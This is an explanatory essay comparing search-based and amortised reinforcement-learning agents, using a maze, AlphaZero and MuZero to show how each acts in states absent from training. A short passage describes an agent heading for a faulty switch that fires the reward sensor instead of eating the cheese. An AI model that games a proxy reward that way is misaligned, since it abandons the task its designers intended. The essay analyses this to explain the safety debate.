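# Decision-time search and trained policy networks as ways to maximise reward in unvisited states

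## Reward, policies and states an agent has never visited

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns which actions to take from numerical feedback, called the reward, without being shown the right action. After it acts and receives a reward, the agent adjusts itself so that later actions bring more reward. Engineers have used this method to build champion board-game programs and robot controllers, and to turn raw language models into assistants.

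Such agents choose their actions in two broad ways. Some search before every action, generating possible futures, comparing them and acting on the best. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, works like this, as does its successor MuZero, which learns its own model of the game instead of starting from the rules. Other agents pass the situation through a trained neural network once and take the action it outputs. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart in situations like those they met in training. They should differ in situations that never came up in training, because a search can work out on the spot which action leads to reward, while a network has to rely on what it learned from past cases. Researchers disagree about how much real systems differ in this way.

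### A maze of six squares

Take a mouse in a maze with two rows of three squares.

```
A---B---C
|       |
D---E   F
```

The lines are openings and everything else is wall, so E is a dead end even though it is next to F. The cheese is at F, and a run ends when the mouse reaches it.

The square the mouse stands on is the state, the situation an agent is in when it must act. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the mouse where it was. The step onto F brings a reward of 1 and every other step brings 0. The mouse's job is to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards from a state onward:

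$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes late rewards count less than early ones. The route from A through B and C to F takes three steps and gives a single reward of 1, on the third step. With γ = 0.9, the return from A is 0.9² = 0.81.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which Barto defines in *Reinforcement Learning* as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. The best policy from A is "right" in A and B, then "down" in C. A value function estimates the expected return from each state. Under the best policy, the values are 1 at C, 0.9 at B, 0.81 at A, 0.729 at D and about 0.656 at E. A related function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. At A, Q is 0.81 for going right but only about 0.656 for going down, because the mouse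 must then come back.

The last ingredient, a model, is optional. A model predicts the next state and reward for any action, so an agent that has one can try out moves without making them. From E, the mouse can use its model to find that left, up, right, right, down ends on the cheese, even if it has never stood on E. The model has to be right about E, which an exact simulator will be but a learned model may not be. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) uses "planning" for any construction of imagined futures from a model, and divides it into two kinds. Decision-time planning, or search, picks the next action. Background planning uses the model during training to improve a policy, and an agent trained that way is as brittle in unfamiliar situations as one that never had a model.

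### Why most states go unvisited

The simplest learner keeps a table with one value per state. After each move it nudges the entry for the state it has just left:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here s′ is the state it moved to and α is a small step size. If every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the mouse's first run from A to the cheese changes only C's entry, to 0.5. On the second run, C's entry rises to 0.75 and B's rises to 0.225, half of 0.9 × 0.5. Value spreads back one square per run. Suppose a closed door between A and D keeps the mouse out of the corner throughout training. The entries for D and E stay at 0, so if someone then opens the door and puts the mouse on E, the table gives it no guidance.

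This is why convergence guarantees for tables of Q-values require the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, with a step size that shrinks at a suitable rate. Under these conditions, which are easy to arrange with six squares, the table converges to the correct values, and so to the best policy.

An agent cannot visit every position in chess during training. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp estimated the total by sampling two million random positions and checking, with helpers, whether each was legal. His estimate is below the upper bounds of 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁶ that *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021) collects from earlier work. A training run of a trillion games, with a hundred positions in each, would reach at most 10¹⁴ positions, or about one in every 5 × 10³⁰ legal positions. For Go, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) computed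 the exact number of legal positions on the full 19 × 19 board in *Combinatorics of Go*, which is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰ (Chessprogramming wiki, *John Tromp*).

That fraction somewhat overstates the problem, since no sensible game would reach most legal chess positions. But even sensible games leave the well-known openings early, and after that the position is usually new. So an unvisited state, meaning one that did not occur in training, is the normal case. It could be a middlegame position that differs from one in a training game only by a pawn moved one square, or a composed puzzle that looks like nothing in any game. When the states an agent meets in use differ in kind from those in its training, and not just individually, researchers call this distribution shift.

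A neural network gets round the table's problem by replacing the separate entries with one function, so that experience in one state changes the output in others. This can work very well. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ states, and in the 1990s Gerald Tesauro's program, which learned a network of position values from games against itself, came to play at the level of the best humans after seeing a sliver of them. (It also looked a move or two ahead, so the network did not do all the work.)

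### What training does to a state it never touches

Policy-gradient methods train the policy network directly. The network, with weights φ, turns a state into action probabilities π_φ(a | s). The agent plays out a run, adds up the return R, and changes the weights by

$$\Delta\phi = \eta \sum_t R\;\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where η is a learning rate. In words: make the actions of high-return runs more probable in the states where the agent took them. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, derive a version with an added bonus for keeping the choices random, as an average over the data collected so far. In either version every term contains a state the agent was actually in. With the door shut, there is no term for E.

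The probabilities at E move all the same, because the weights are shared. To a first approximation, an update from action a in a visited state s changes the log-probability of some action a′ at E by

$$\eta R\;\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s) \cdot \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a' \mid E)$$

If the policy were a table, s and E would have separate parameters, so the product of the two gradients would be zero and the policy at E would keep its initial values. In a network, the product depends on the architecture and the current weights, and the resulting change to the policy at E is never tested against reward.

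Suppose the network's inputs are the mouse's row and column numbers. In training the mouse only ever has to choose in the top row, so the row number never varies and the correct move depends only on the column: right in the first and second, down in the third. If the mouse is then placed on E, in the second column, it will quite likely go right, into the wall between it and the cheese. A network that is given a picture of the whole maze, and has trained on thousands of different mazes, may have learned something close to route-finding and choose the correct move from E at the first attempt. The training rule is the same in both cases, but the networks generalise differently, and the update formula does not determine how.

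### Where "amortised" comes from

Researchers call a network that answers in one pass an amortised policy, because the computation done upfront is spread over many later answers. The term came to reinforcement learning from probabilistic inference, which means working out hidden causes from observations. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) used "amortized inference" for algorithms that do computation upfront so that they can answer a wide range of later queries quickly.

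A year later Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, contrasted this with the usual "memoryless" algorithms, which start afresh on every query, even one they have just answered. They suspected that people are not memoryless. In their first experiment 146 people judged which officers in a military hierarchy had defected, knowing that an officer defects with probability 0.7 if the superior did and 0.3 if not. One group answered a simple question before a harder one that contained it, and the other answered them in the opposite order. Answers to the simple question predicted answers to the hard one only when the simple one came first (a correlation of 0.28, against −0.11). In a second experiment that order also made people faster. The correlation is modest, but it suggests that amortising has a drawback as well as a benefit, because errors in a stored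 answer carry over to the answers built on it.

Machine learning researchers took up the idea on a large scale with variational autoencoders, in which an "encoder" network learns to output the solution to an inference problem for each image. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) timed one on handwritten digits. The encoder handled a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, about 25,000 times faster than solving them from scratch to the same quality.

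Reinforcement learning can be treated as inference by asking which actions are probable given that the run went optimally, rather than which actions maximise reward. The probability of "optimal" is defined to grow exponentially with the return. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, showed that a common generalisation of reinforcement learning, which also favours random choices, is equivalent to exact inference when the environment is deterministic and to variational inference, an approximate method, when it is not. Choosing an action is then an inference problem, and a policy network is its encoder. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, drew that conclusion for policy networks trained with regularisation that favours random choices, and Amos applies the term "amortisation" to policy learning generally.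 Reinforcement learning researchers had already been training policy networks for years without calling it amortisation.

### Two optimisation problems

Amos writes down both ways of getting an action. One can solve for the state at hand:

$$a^*(s) \in \arg\max_a\; Q(s, a)$$

Or one can fit a single function over many states and use it from then on:

$$\theta^* \in \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}\,[\,Q(s, \pi_\theta(s))\,]$$

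The agent solves the upper line for one action at every state it meets, while training solves the lower line once for a set of weights θ. The distribution p determines which states count. In practice p is the replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience, and Amos states that a policy amortises only the control problems in that buffer. A state with no probability under p contributes nothing to the average, so the objective does not directly constrain what π_θ does there.

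A fully amortised policy, in Amos's definition, does not access the objective when it acts. If the cheese is moved to E after training and the door is open, a network that receives only the mouse's own square as input will still go right, right, down. A search with the new reward in its model will go down and then right. Marino and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of a direct mapping from states to actions, which cannot adapt to a new objective because it gets feedback from the objective only in training. If the network also receives the cheese's position as an input, a new position gives it another unvisited state, and whether it acts well there depends on how it generalises.

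An amortised policy can also fall short of the best policy of the same form in states the agent has visited. Marino and colleagues call this shortfall the amortisation gap. In their tests on simulated robots, it had a minor effect on final performance and did more harm to exploration during training. We can therefore infer little from the gap in visited states about how large the shortfall will be in unvisited ones.

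The upper line usually depends on generalisation too. An agent with an exact simulator and enough time can compute Q, but in most systems a learned network supplies at least part of it, and that network's output at E is also a guess. Amos warns that a stronger optimiser can exploit optimistic errors in a learned value estimate and end up with worse behaviour on the real system. Where an agent can check the quality of an amortised answer with little computation, Amos suggests using the fast network and falling back on a slower optimiser when the answer fails the check.

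The two problems also do not divide all agents into two groups. AlphaZero and MuZero, for example, combine search with trained networks. Millidge and colleagues found that planning algorithms mostly solve afresh for each state and that model-free learning mostly amortises, but they treat this as a pattern in existing work with gaps left to fill. Some control methods compute a new policy for each state, and a network could in principle output a whole plan in one pass.

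### Three meanings of "maximises reward"

The claim that an agent maximises reward can mean at least three things, and arguments about search tend to slide between them.

Maximising reward can mean that the agent gets high reward. We can check this by running the agent and adding up its rewards. An agent that only follows the written list "right, right, down" earns 0.81 starting from A, which is the most any agent can earn.

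Maximising reward can mean that the agent's computation compares actions by the reward it predicts for them. The strip of paper can get high reward without comparing anything, while a search compares actions even when it fails to get high reward. For example, if the mouse's model has an imaginary door between E and F, a search from E will compare the options correctly according to that model, choose "right", and send the mouse into the wall.

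It can also mean that the agent prefers reward to the task the reward stood for. Designers usually want a task done, such as the mouse eating the cheese, and use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in such as the signal from a sensor under F. Suppose that a faulty switch on E sets off the same signal and ends the run. From A, the switch is two steps away, for a return of 0.9, and the cheese is three steps away, for a return of 0.81. A search that compares actions by predicted reward will head for the switch if its model counts the signal as reward, and for F if its model counts eaten cheese. A policy network that trained before the fault appeared will probably carry on to the cheese. If it trained with the fault in place and stumbled on the switch often enough, it will go to the switch, without comparing actions at the moment it acts.

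The dispute over search involves all three meanings. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that amortised agents repeat what earned reward in the past, while planners aim at reward itself. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that the trained network sets the goal even during a search.

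## How AlphaZero and MuZero choose a move

To tell which of these views fits AlphaZero and MuZero, we need to know what numbers their searches compare and where those numbers come from. Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which starts from the current state (the root) and grows a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time, running more simulations through the branches that look promising.

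In older programs of this kind, each simulation played the game out to the end with quick, often random moves, and the result was the simulation's score. The first AlphaGo programs combined these playouts with a network's estimates. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program that AlphaZero generalises, dropped the playouts (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Since then, most simulations have stopped partway through the game and used a network's estimate of the result as the score.

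The search uses a single network that takes a state and outputs a probability for each action, called the prior, and an estimate of how the game will end, called the value.

### One simulation

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) uses a one-player game with two decisions to illustrate a faster variant of the search. The same game illustrates the ordinary search equally well.

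```
s --left---> end, score 1
s --right--> t --left---> end, score -3
             t --right--> end, score 2
```

The player should go right twice. Suppose the network is untrained and gives every move a prior of 0.5 and every unfinished state a value of 0. The first simulation only adds s to the tree. If ties go left, the next six simulations go left, and each returns the game's own score of 1. The eighth simulation runs as follows.

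In the first step, selection, the program takes the action with the highest selection score (formula explained below) at each state already in the tree. At s, left now scores 1.175 and right scores 1.225, so the simulation goes right and arrives at t.

The next step is expansion. Since t is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, along with the network's prior for each of t's two moves.

The program then evaluates this new leaf. The game is not over at t, so the program uses the network's value, 0. If the simulation had reached the end of the game, the program would have used the true score instead.

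In the last step, called backup, the program carries the leaf's value back along the path, adds one to the visit count of each action on it, and updates each action's average value. Going right from s now has one visit and an average of 0. In a two-player game, the value's sign flips at every turn, because a good result for one player is a bad one for the other.

The search tries right from s a second time after 20 simulations have left s, and it must then choose between two tied moves at t. If it picks right at t, the simulation returns 2 and the search soon settles on the best line. If it picks left at t, the simulation returns −3. The average for going right from s then drops to −1.5, because it includes a blunder the player could avoid, and the search does not try right from s again until 231 simulations have left s.

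Chess programs traditionally avoid this by using minimax, which assumes that each side plays its best move at every step. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue for averaging instead because neural networks occasionally make large errors. Minimax carries the largest of these errors up to the root, while averaging over many leaves tends to cancel them out.

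### The selection score, and a move the network dislikes

The score of action a in a given state of the tree is

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here Q(a) is the average value from the simulations that have taken action a from this state, or 0 if none has. P(a) is the network's prior for a, n(a) is the number of simulations that have taken a, and N is the total for all actions from this state. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, a bonus that is large for actions with a high prior, shrinks as more simulations take the action, and grows slowly while they take others.

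Plain Monte Carlo tree search uses a different bonus, c√(log N / n(a)). Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) compare the two bonuses in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, a study of AlphaZero agents in mazes that change after training. The plain bonus contains no prior and is infinite for an untried action, so the search tries every action once before it tries any action twice. On an empty Go board, with 361 points and the option to pass, this would take nearly half of 800 simulations at the root alone. Using the prior avoids this, but the search may then leave an action untried for a long time.

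Take a state with two moves, A and B. The prior is 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B, c is 1, and every simulation through A keeps its average at 0.5. As long as B is untried, the scores after N simulations are

$$\text{score}(A) = 0.5 + 0.95\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N}, \qquad \text{score}(B) = 0.05\,\sqrt{N}$$

After 100 simulations A leads by 0.594 to 0.5. After 135 the scores are 0.5812 and 0.5809, and after 136 B is ahead and gets its first visit. The wait depends heavily on the prior:

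| Prior on B | Simulations before B's first visit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 136 |
| 0.01 | 2,695 |
| 0.001 | about 252,000 |

A's own bonus soon becomes small, so B's turn comes roughly when c·P(B)·√N reaches Q(A). Rearranged, that is

$$N \approx \left(\frac{Q(A)}{c\,P(B)}\right)^2$$

The wait therefore grows roughly with the inverse square of the prior. The formula gives 100 and 2,500 for the first two rows, and A's remaining bonus accounts for the difference from the values in the table.

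Whether such a wait matters depends on the search budget. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, so in this example it would never try B if the prior on B were below about 0.019. In its matches it searched about 60,000 chess positions per second (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, 2018). At one position per simulation, 2,695 simulations take a twentieth of a second and 252,000 take about four seconds, but a prior of 0.0001 would mean a wait of seven minutes. These times are for a move at the root. A state deeper in the tree gets only the simulations that pass through it, so a strong reply three moves ahead can stay untried for much longer.

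How soon the search tries a new move also depends on what a value of 0 means. AlphaGo Zero's values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so an untried move B starts at the value of an even game. That is worse than move A if A averages 0.5, but if A averaged −0.5, the second simulation would already go to B. A search on this scale therefore tries more moves when the position looks bad than when it looks good. MuZero scales its values to run from 0 to 1, so an untried move starts at the bottom of the scale.

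### Why the program plays the most visited move

When the search budget runs out, AlphaZero plays the root action with the most visits, not the one with the highest average value. An action tried once may have a high average only because the network overestimated the value of a single leaf. An action collects hundreds of visits only if its score stays high as the search explores more of the positions that follow it.

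The drawback is that a winning move found late in the search may not get enough visits to be played. Suppose the search first tries B after 136 visits to A, and B wins by force, so each visit to it returns 1. Every later simulation then goes to B. After 200 simulations, A has 136 visits and B has 64, so the program plays A even though it has found the win. After 800 simulations, B has 664 visits and the program plays B.

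Grill and colleagues worked out what the visit counts approximate in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020). It is the set of action probabilities π that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term is the expected value. The second penalises deviation from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The weight λ_N is roughly c/√N, so the prior's influence shrinks as the number of simulations grows but never reaches zero. Frankston and Howard note that the solution is essentially the policy at which all actions have equal selection scores.

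In the example where B is the winning move, the exact solution gives B a probability of about 87% after 200 simulations, while the visit counts give it 32%. After 800 simulations, the exact solution gives 93% and the visit counts give 83%. Grill and colleagues changed the program to act on the exact solution instead of the visit counts and made two related changes. The modified program reliably beat the original. They expected using visit counts to hurt play most when the program runs few simulations.

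The search also keeps returning to moves it has found to be worse. Frankston and Howard ran it on two slot machines that pay 1 or −1, one paying 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. The share of simulations spent on the worse machine shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, but never reaches zero. For the same reason, the search eventually tries every move with a prior above zero, and convergence guarantees for such searches start from this property.

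### How the search trains the network

AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself, running a search for every move. For each position in a game it stores the share of root visits that each move received, π, and the result of the game for the player to move, z, which is −1, 0 or 1. Training then adjusts the network's prior p and value v to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

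plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part pulls the value towards the actual result. The second pulls the prior towards the visit counts, and so distils the search into the network. The improved network guides the next searches, which produce better targets. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this loop over 44 million games in nine hours, on about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

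Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) had independently invented the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and called it expert iteration. The search is the expert, and the network is the apprentice that learns to imitate it. The network in turn guides the search, which improves the search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that a search finds strong actions from a single state but learns nothing that carries over to other positions, and that the network provides this generalisation.

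Their experiments used the connection game Hex on a 9 × 9 board. A network trained on the moves of a plain 10,000-simulation search was about as strong as the search itself, winning 87 of 162 games against it without any lookahead. When the network guided the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. Doubling the plain search's simulations raised its win rate only to 56%.

In the same study, a network trained to predict the search's full visit counts was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained to predict only the chosen move, although both predicted the search's choice equally well. (Elo is the rating scale used in chess, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.) The counts show which alternatives were nearly as good, so training on them can make the network more accurate on the decisions where a mistake does serious harm.

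A move that the search never tries gets a target of zero. Training then lowers its prior further, so the next search would need even more simulations to reach it. Grill and colleagues list this among the problems with visit counts.

To fix this, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the prior with a weight of one quarter, but only at the root and only during self-play training. In Go the noise mostly falls on a few moves. If half of it landed on a move B with a prior of 0.01, the prior would rise to 0.1325 and B would get its first visit after 26 simulations instead of 2,695. Anthony and colleagues did not use this noise because their selection formula kept the plain bonus and so tried every root move at least once.

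All of these targets come from positions that occurred in the self-play games. The search also evaluates many positions that the game never reaches, but training has no targets for them. In those states, as in any other unvisited state, the prior and value come from generalisation.

### What MuZero replaces

AlphaZero's search can try a move because a simulator applies the rules of the game. MuZero has no simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced it with three learned functions:

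$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function h turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. In Go the observations are the last eight board positions, and in Atari video games they are the last 32 frames and the accompanying actions. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes the place of AlphaZero's network and outputs a prior and a value for each hidden state.

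A simulation has the same four steps as before, except that to expand a leaf MuZero calls g and then f. Atari games also give points along the way, so for a path of l steps the backup carries predicted rewards as well as the leaf's value:

$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l$$

To train the functions, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, computes the hidden state at its start, and feeds the next five actions through g in turn. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the reward the agent received, the predicted value with the return that followed, and the prior with the visit counts from the search at that step. It then adjusts h, g and f together to reduce all three errors.

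Under this objective, the hidden state needs to keep only what helps to predict reward, value and policy. It does not have to look like the board or the screen, or contain enough information to reconstruct it. The model can therefore leave out a lot of irrelevant detail, but training does not push it to represent a feature of the world that never affected those predictions, even if that feature becomes important later. The five actions are ones that the agent took, so the model's output for any other action is again a generalisation.

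Schrittwieser and colleagues list three uses of the rules that MuZero's learned model takes over: computing the next state, listing the legal moves, and detecting the end of the game. MuZero still uses the list of legal moves at the root. Deeper in the tree, only a low prior keeps the search away from illegal moves, which works because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its games. AlphaZero stops a simulation at checkmate and uses the real result, whereas MuZero's search can continue past checkmate, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value.

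### Where true reward enters

The table marks each point at which the two systems use either the real game or a learned estimate of it.

| | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Next state in the search | Exact rules | Learned dynamics function |
| Reward along a simulated path | None before the game ends | Learned dynamics function |
| Value of an unfinished leaf | Learned value | Learned value |
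| Value of a finished game in the search | True score | Learned value |
| Training target for the value | True result | True result in board games; in Atari, ten real rewards and then the search's own value estimate |
| Training target for the prior | Visit counts | Visit counts |
| Training target for the reward | None needed | True reward in Atari; none in board games |

An AlphaZero search uses true reward only when a simulation reaches the end of a game. In a chess opening, hardly any simulations do, so the search mostly compares network estimates of positions some moves ahead. Two moves from checkmate, many simulations reach the end, and their true scores can outweigh an inaccurate network estimate of the position. The share of true reward in the comparison therefore varies from state to state, even with the same program and search budget.

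At decision time, MuZero's search compares only the predictions of its three learned functions. True reward shaped those functions during training, but the search does not use it.

The difference would show if the rules changed after training, for example so that stalemate counted as a win. AlphaZero's simulator would return the new score for every stalemate its search reached, but its value network would still rate all other positions by the old rule. MuZero would keep playing by the old rule in every position until it had trained on games under the new one.

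### Strength with and without search

Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with and without search in a tournament. The trained network alone, playing the move with the highest prior probability, reached an Elo rating of 3,055. The full program, with five seconds of search per move, reached 5,185. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

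The bare network was still a strong player, rated just below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 with a search spread over 176 graphics processors. The versions with and without search both played normal games of Go from an empty board, so the gap between their ratings measures what search adds on the kind of position the network had trained for.

Silver and colleagues plotted AlphaZero's strength against thinking time but gave no rating for the network alone. In the final match, AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, winning 155 and losing 6. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Silver and colleagues also published snapshots of one search from the match, taken after between a hundred and a million simulations. The search examined pushing the c-pawn, but AlphaZero chose to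 push the d-pawn.

MuZero's results differ between Go and Atari. In Go, longer searches kept making it much stronger, as they did for AlphaZero. With up to ten seconds per move, it played about as well as AlphaZero, which had the exact rules, although MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second.

Search added much less across 57 Atari games, where MuZero set a new record for average score. MuZero already did well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing straight from the prior. Its scores rose a little up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and slipped slightly. In a separate test on the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, it learned to play well even when it trained with six simulations per move, fewer than the eight actions available.

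Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small gain in Atari. By the end of training, the policy network may have learned to choose nearly as well without search, or the learned model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go, so that looking further ahead introduces more errors. The scores are consistent with both explanations. If the first is right, the network needs little help from search in an unvisited state, but if the second is right, search would not help much there even when the network chooses badly.

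## The view that search maximises reward wherever it is run

Beren Millidge and Gwern Branwen argue that a search maximises reward from whatever state it starts in. They reason that the optimisation happens in the state itself, so the procedure is the same whether or not the agent has been there before. Millidge, an AI researcher, wrote the Conjecture post on direct and amortised optimisation. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, has defended a similar position in online exchanges with Turner.

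### Optimising afresh in each state

Millidge contrasts amortised optimisation with direct optimisation, his term for computing the best response to a situation on the spot, as Monte Carlo tree search does. The two may well choose the same actions when compute is limited, so he asks what would happen if it were infinite. A direct optimiser would find the best solution to the problem in front of it, while an amortised optimiser would find the best prediction of that solution given its training data, which could still be wrong if the data do not contain the answer. For example, more training on the same runs would not teach the mouse that trained behind a closed door what to do at E.

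Millidge expects an amortised agent to stay close to its past behaviour, even in unfamiliar states. A search can depart arbitrarily far from that behaviour, limited mainly by computing time, because the tree grows exponentially with depth. In chess, a tree search needs only the rules and a very large amount of compute to play arbitrarily well, whereas an amortised player would have to see millions of games. Millidge distinguishes the two kinds of system mainly because he expects them to differ in safety.

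Millidge is more cautious about how well search works in practice. Planning has done extremely well in board games but much less well in tasks with chance events, hidden information or very many possible actions. Almost all successful planners use a trained network to suggest actions or evaluate leaves. He guesses that advanced AI will be a hybrid of this kind, with most of the work amortised, but says he is highly uncertain. For real systems, it therefore matters a lot whether search still optimises reward directly when a network supplies most of its numbers.

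### The network as a cache

Gwern answers that the network is a cache, a store of earlier results that makes a program faster without changing what it computes. On this account, AlphaZero's value network stores an approximation to what a much larger search would have returned. Where the stored value is wrong, growing the tree past that leaf replaces it with estimates from later positions, and eventually with the scores of finished games. With enough simulations, the tree becomes the complete game tree, with true reward at every leaf, and the network's errors no longer affect the result. Gwern concludes that the whole system optimises reward and that the network's mistakes only slow it down. Turner replies that AlphaZero as a whole does not optimise reward, because so much depends on the learned network at its leaves.

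The analogy between a value network and a cache is weakest in unvisited states. An ordinary cache returns a result the program has already computed or reports a miss. A value network returns a number for every state, with no sign of whether it was trained on a thousand similar games or none.

Gwern's best example is how Go programs play when they are ahead. The player with more points wins, regardless of the margin. Programs that used Monte Carlo tree search became known for giving up points in games they were winning. Suppose a bold move wins 80% of simulations, usually by 20 points, and a safe move wins 95%, usually by half a point. A player who valued territory for its own sake would choose the bold move. The search backs up 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so it compares 0.80 with 0.95 and chooses the safe move. When the program is behind, it gambles for the same reason, preferring a wild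 attack that wins 20% of simulations to a solid move that wins 10% and otherwise loses by very little.

Territory is a proxy that usually goes together with winning, but the search gives up territory when doing so makes a win more likely. This example is strongest for the older programs that played every simulation to the end of the game. The simplest of them had no trained network, so no position had been visited in training, and the preference for safe wins can only have come from the search and its scoring. Even these programs maximised the chance of winning a simulated game, which is not quite the same as the chance of winning the real one. In AlphaZero, a value network trained on wins and losses would also rate the safe move higher, so the preference could come from the network as easily as from the search.

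### Sparse sampling

A theorem in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) supports much of Millidge and Gwern's view. It applies to an agent with a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. The number of states may be infinite, so the agent cannot list them or store a value for each.

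The algorithm builds a small random tree from the current state. Let k be the number of actions, C a sample size and H a depth.

1. For each action, draw C next states from the simulator.
2. Do the same from each of those states, and so on down to depth H, where every state gets the value 0.
3. Work back up the tree. The estimated Q-value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average over its C sampled next states, each valued at its own best action:

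$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\max_{a'}\hat Q_{h-1}(s'_i,a')$$

4. Take the action with the highest estimate at the root, then build a new tree in the next state.

The tree is enough even if it contains only a tiny fraction of the possible futures, because the agent needs only the average value of the next states, not the probability of each one. The accuracy of an average over C samples depends on C, not on how many states exist.

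Kearns and colleagues proved that, for any tolerance δ, the resulting policy earns within δ of the best possible expected return from every state. The cost of each decision is of order (kC)^H, where

$$H = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{\lambda}{V_{\max}} \right\rceil, \qquad C = \frac{V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\left(2H\log\frac{kHV_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2} + \log\frac{R_{\max}}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\delta(1-\gamma)^2}{4}$$

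Here R_max is the largest possible reward and V_max is R_max/(1−γ). The formulas don't include the number of states, or anything about past experience, because the algorithm has no training phase. For an agent with an exact simulator and enough time, it makes no difference whether a state has been visited before.

The bound on simulator calls grows exponentially with H. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, H is 101 and C is about nine trillion, so the bound is more than 10^1,300 calls to choose a single action. Kearns and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the number of calls, such as drawing fewer samples deeper in the tree, merging repeated states, and using value estimates at the leaves instead of 0. In a deterministic environment, one sample per action is enough, so the tree has k^H paths.

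No algorithm can avoid exponentially many simulator calls in general. The proof uses a binary tree of depth H with a single reward at a randomly chosen leaf. The simulator's outputs contain no hint of where the reward is, so any planner that relies on the simulator alone needs on the order of 2^H calls to find it. A trained network can avoid needing so many calls if past cases contain hints about where reward tends to be, but the agent then depends on those hints being right in its current state.

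### Does tree search converge?

Sparse sampling tries bad actions as often as good ones. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced a more selective algorithm, UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search with the plain, logarithmic bonus. Its main theorem applies to an agent with a simulator, in problems with a fixed number of steps, finitely many actions and rewards between 0 and 1. As the number of simulations n grows, the error in the root's estimated value falls like log(n)/n, and the probability of choosing a wrong action goes to zero. Gwern's claim that the network's errors stop mattering with enough search depends on this kind of convergence.

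The original proof has a gap, as Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) explain in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The results that come back to a state in the tree are not independent draws, because they depend on choices further down that change as the search goes on. Kocsis and Szepesvári's argument needs the averages of these results to settle exponentially fast, which is unlikely to hold in general. Shah and colleagues replaced the logarithmic bonus with one that grows like N^(1/4)/√n(a). For a tree of fixed depth H they proved that, with the best settings,

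$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V_n(s)] - V^*(s)\,\right| \;\le\; \gamma^H \varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2})$$

where V* is the true optimal value and ε₀ is the largest error of the value function used at the leaves. More simulations shrink only the last term. To shrink the other, the agent needs a deeper tree or a better value function.

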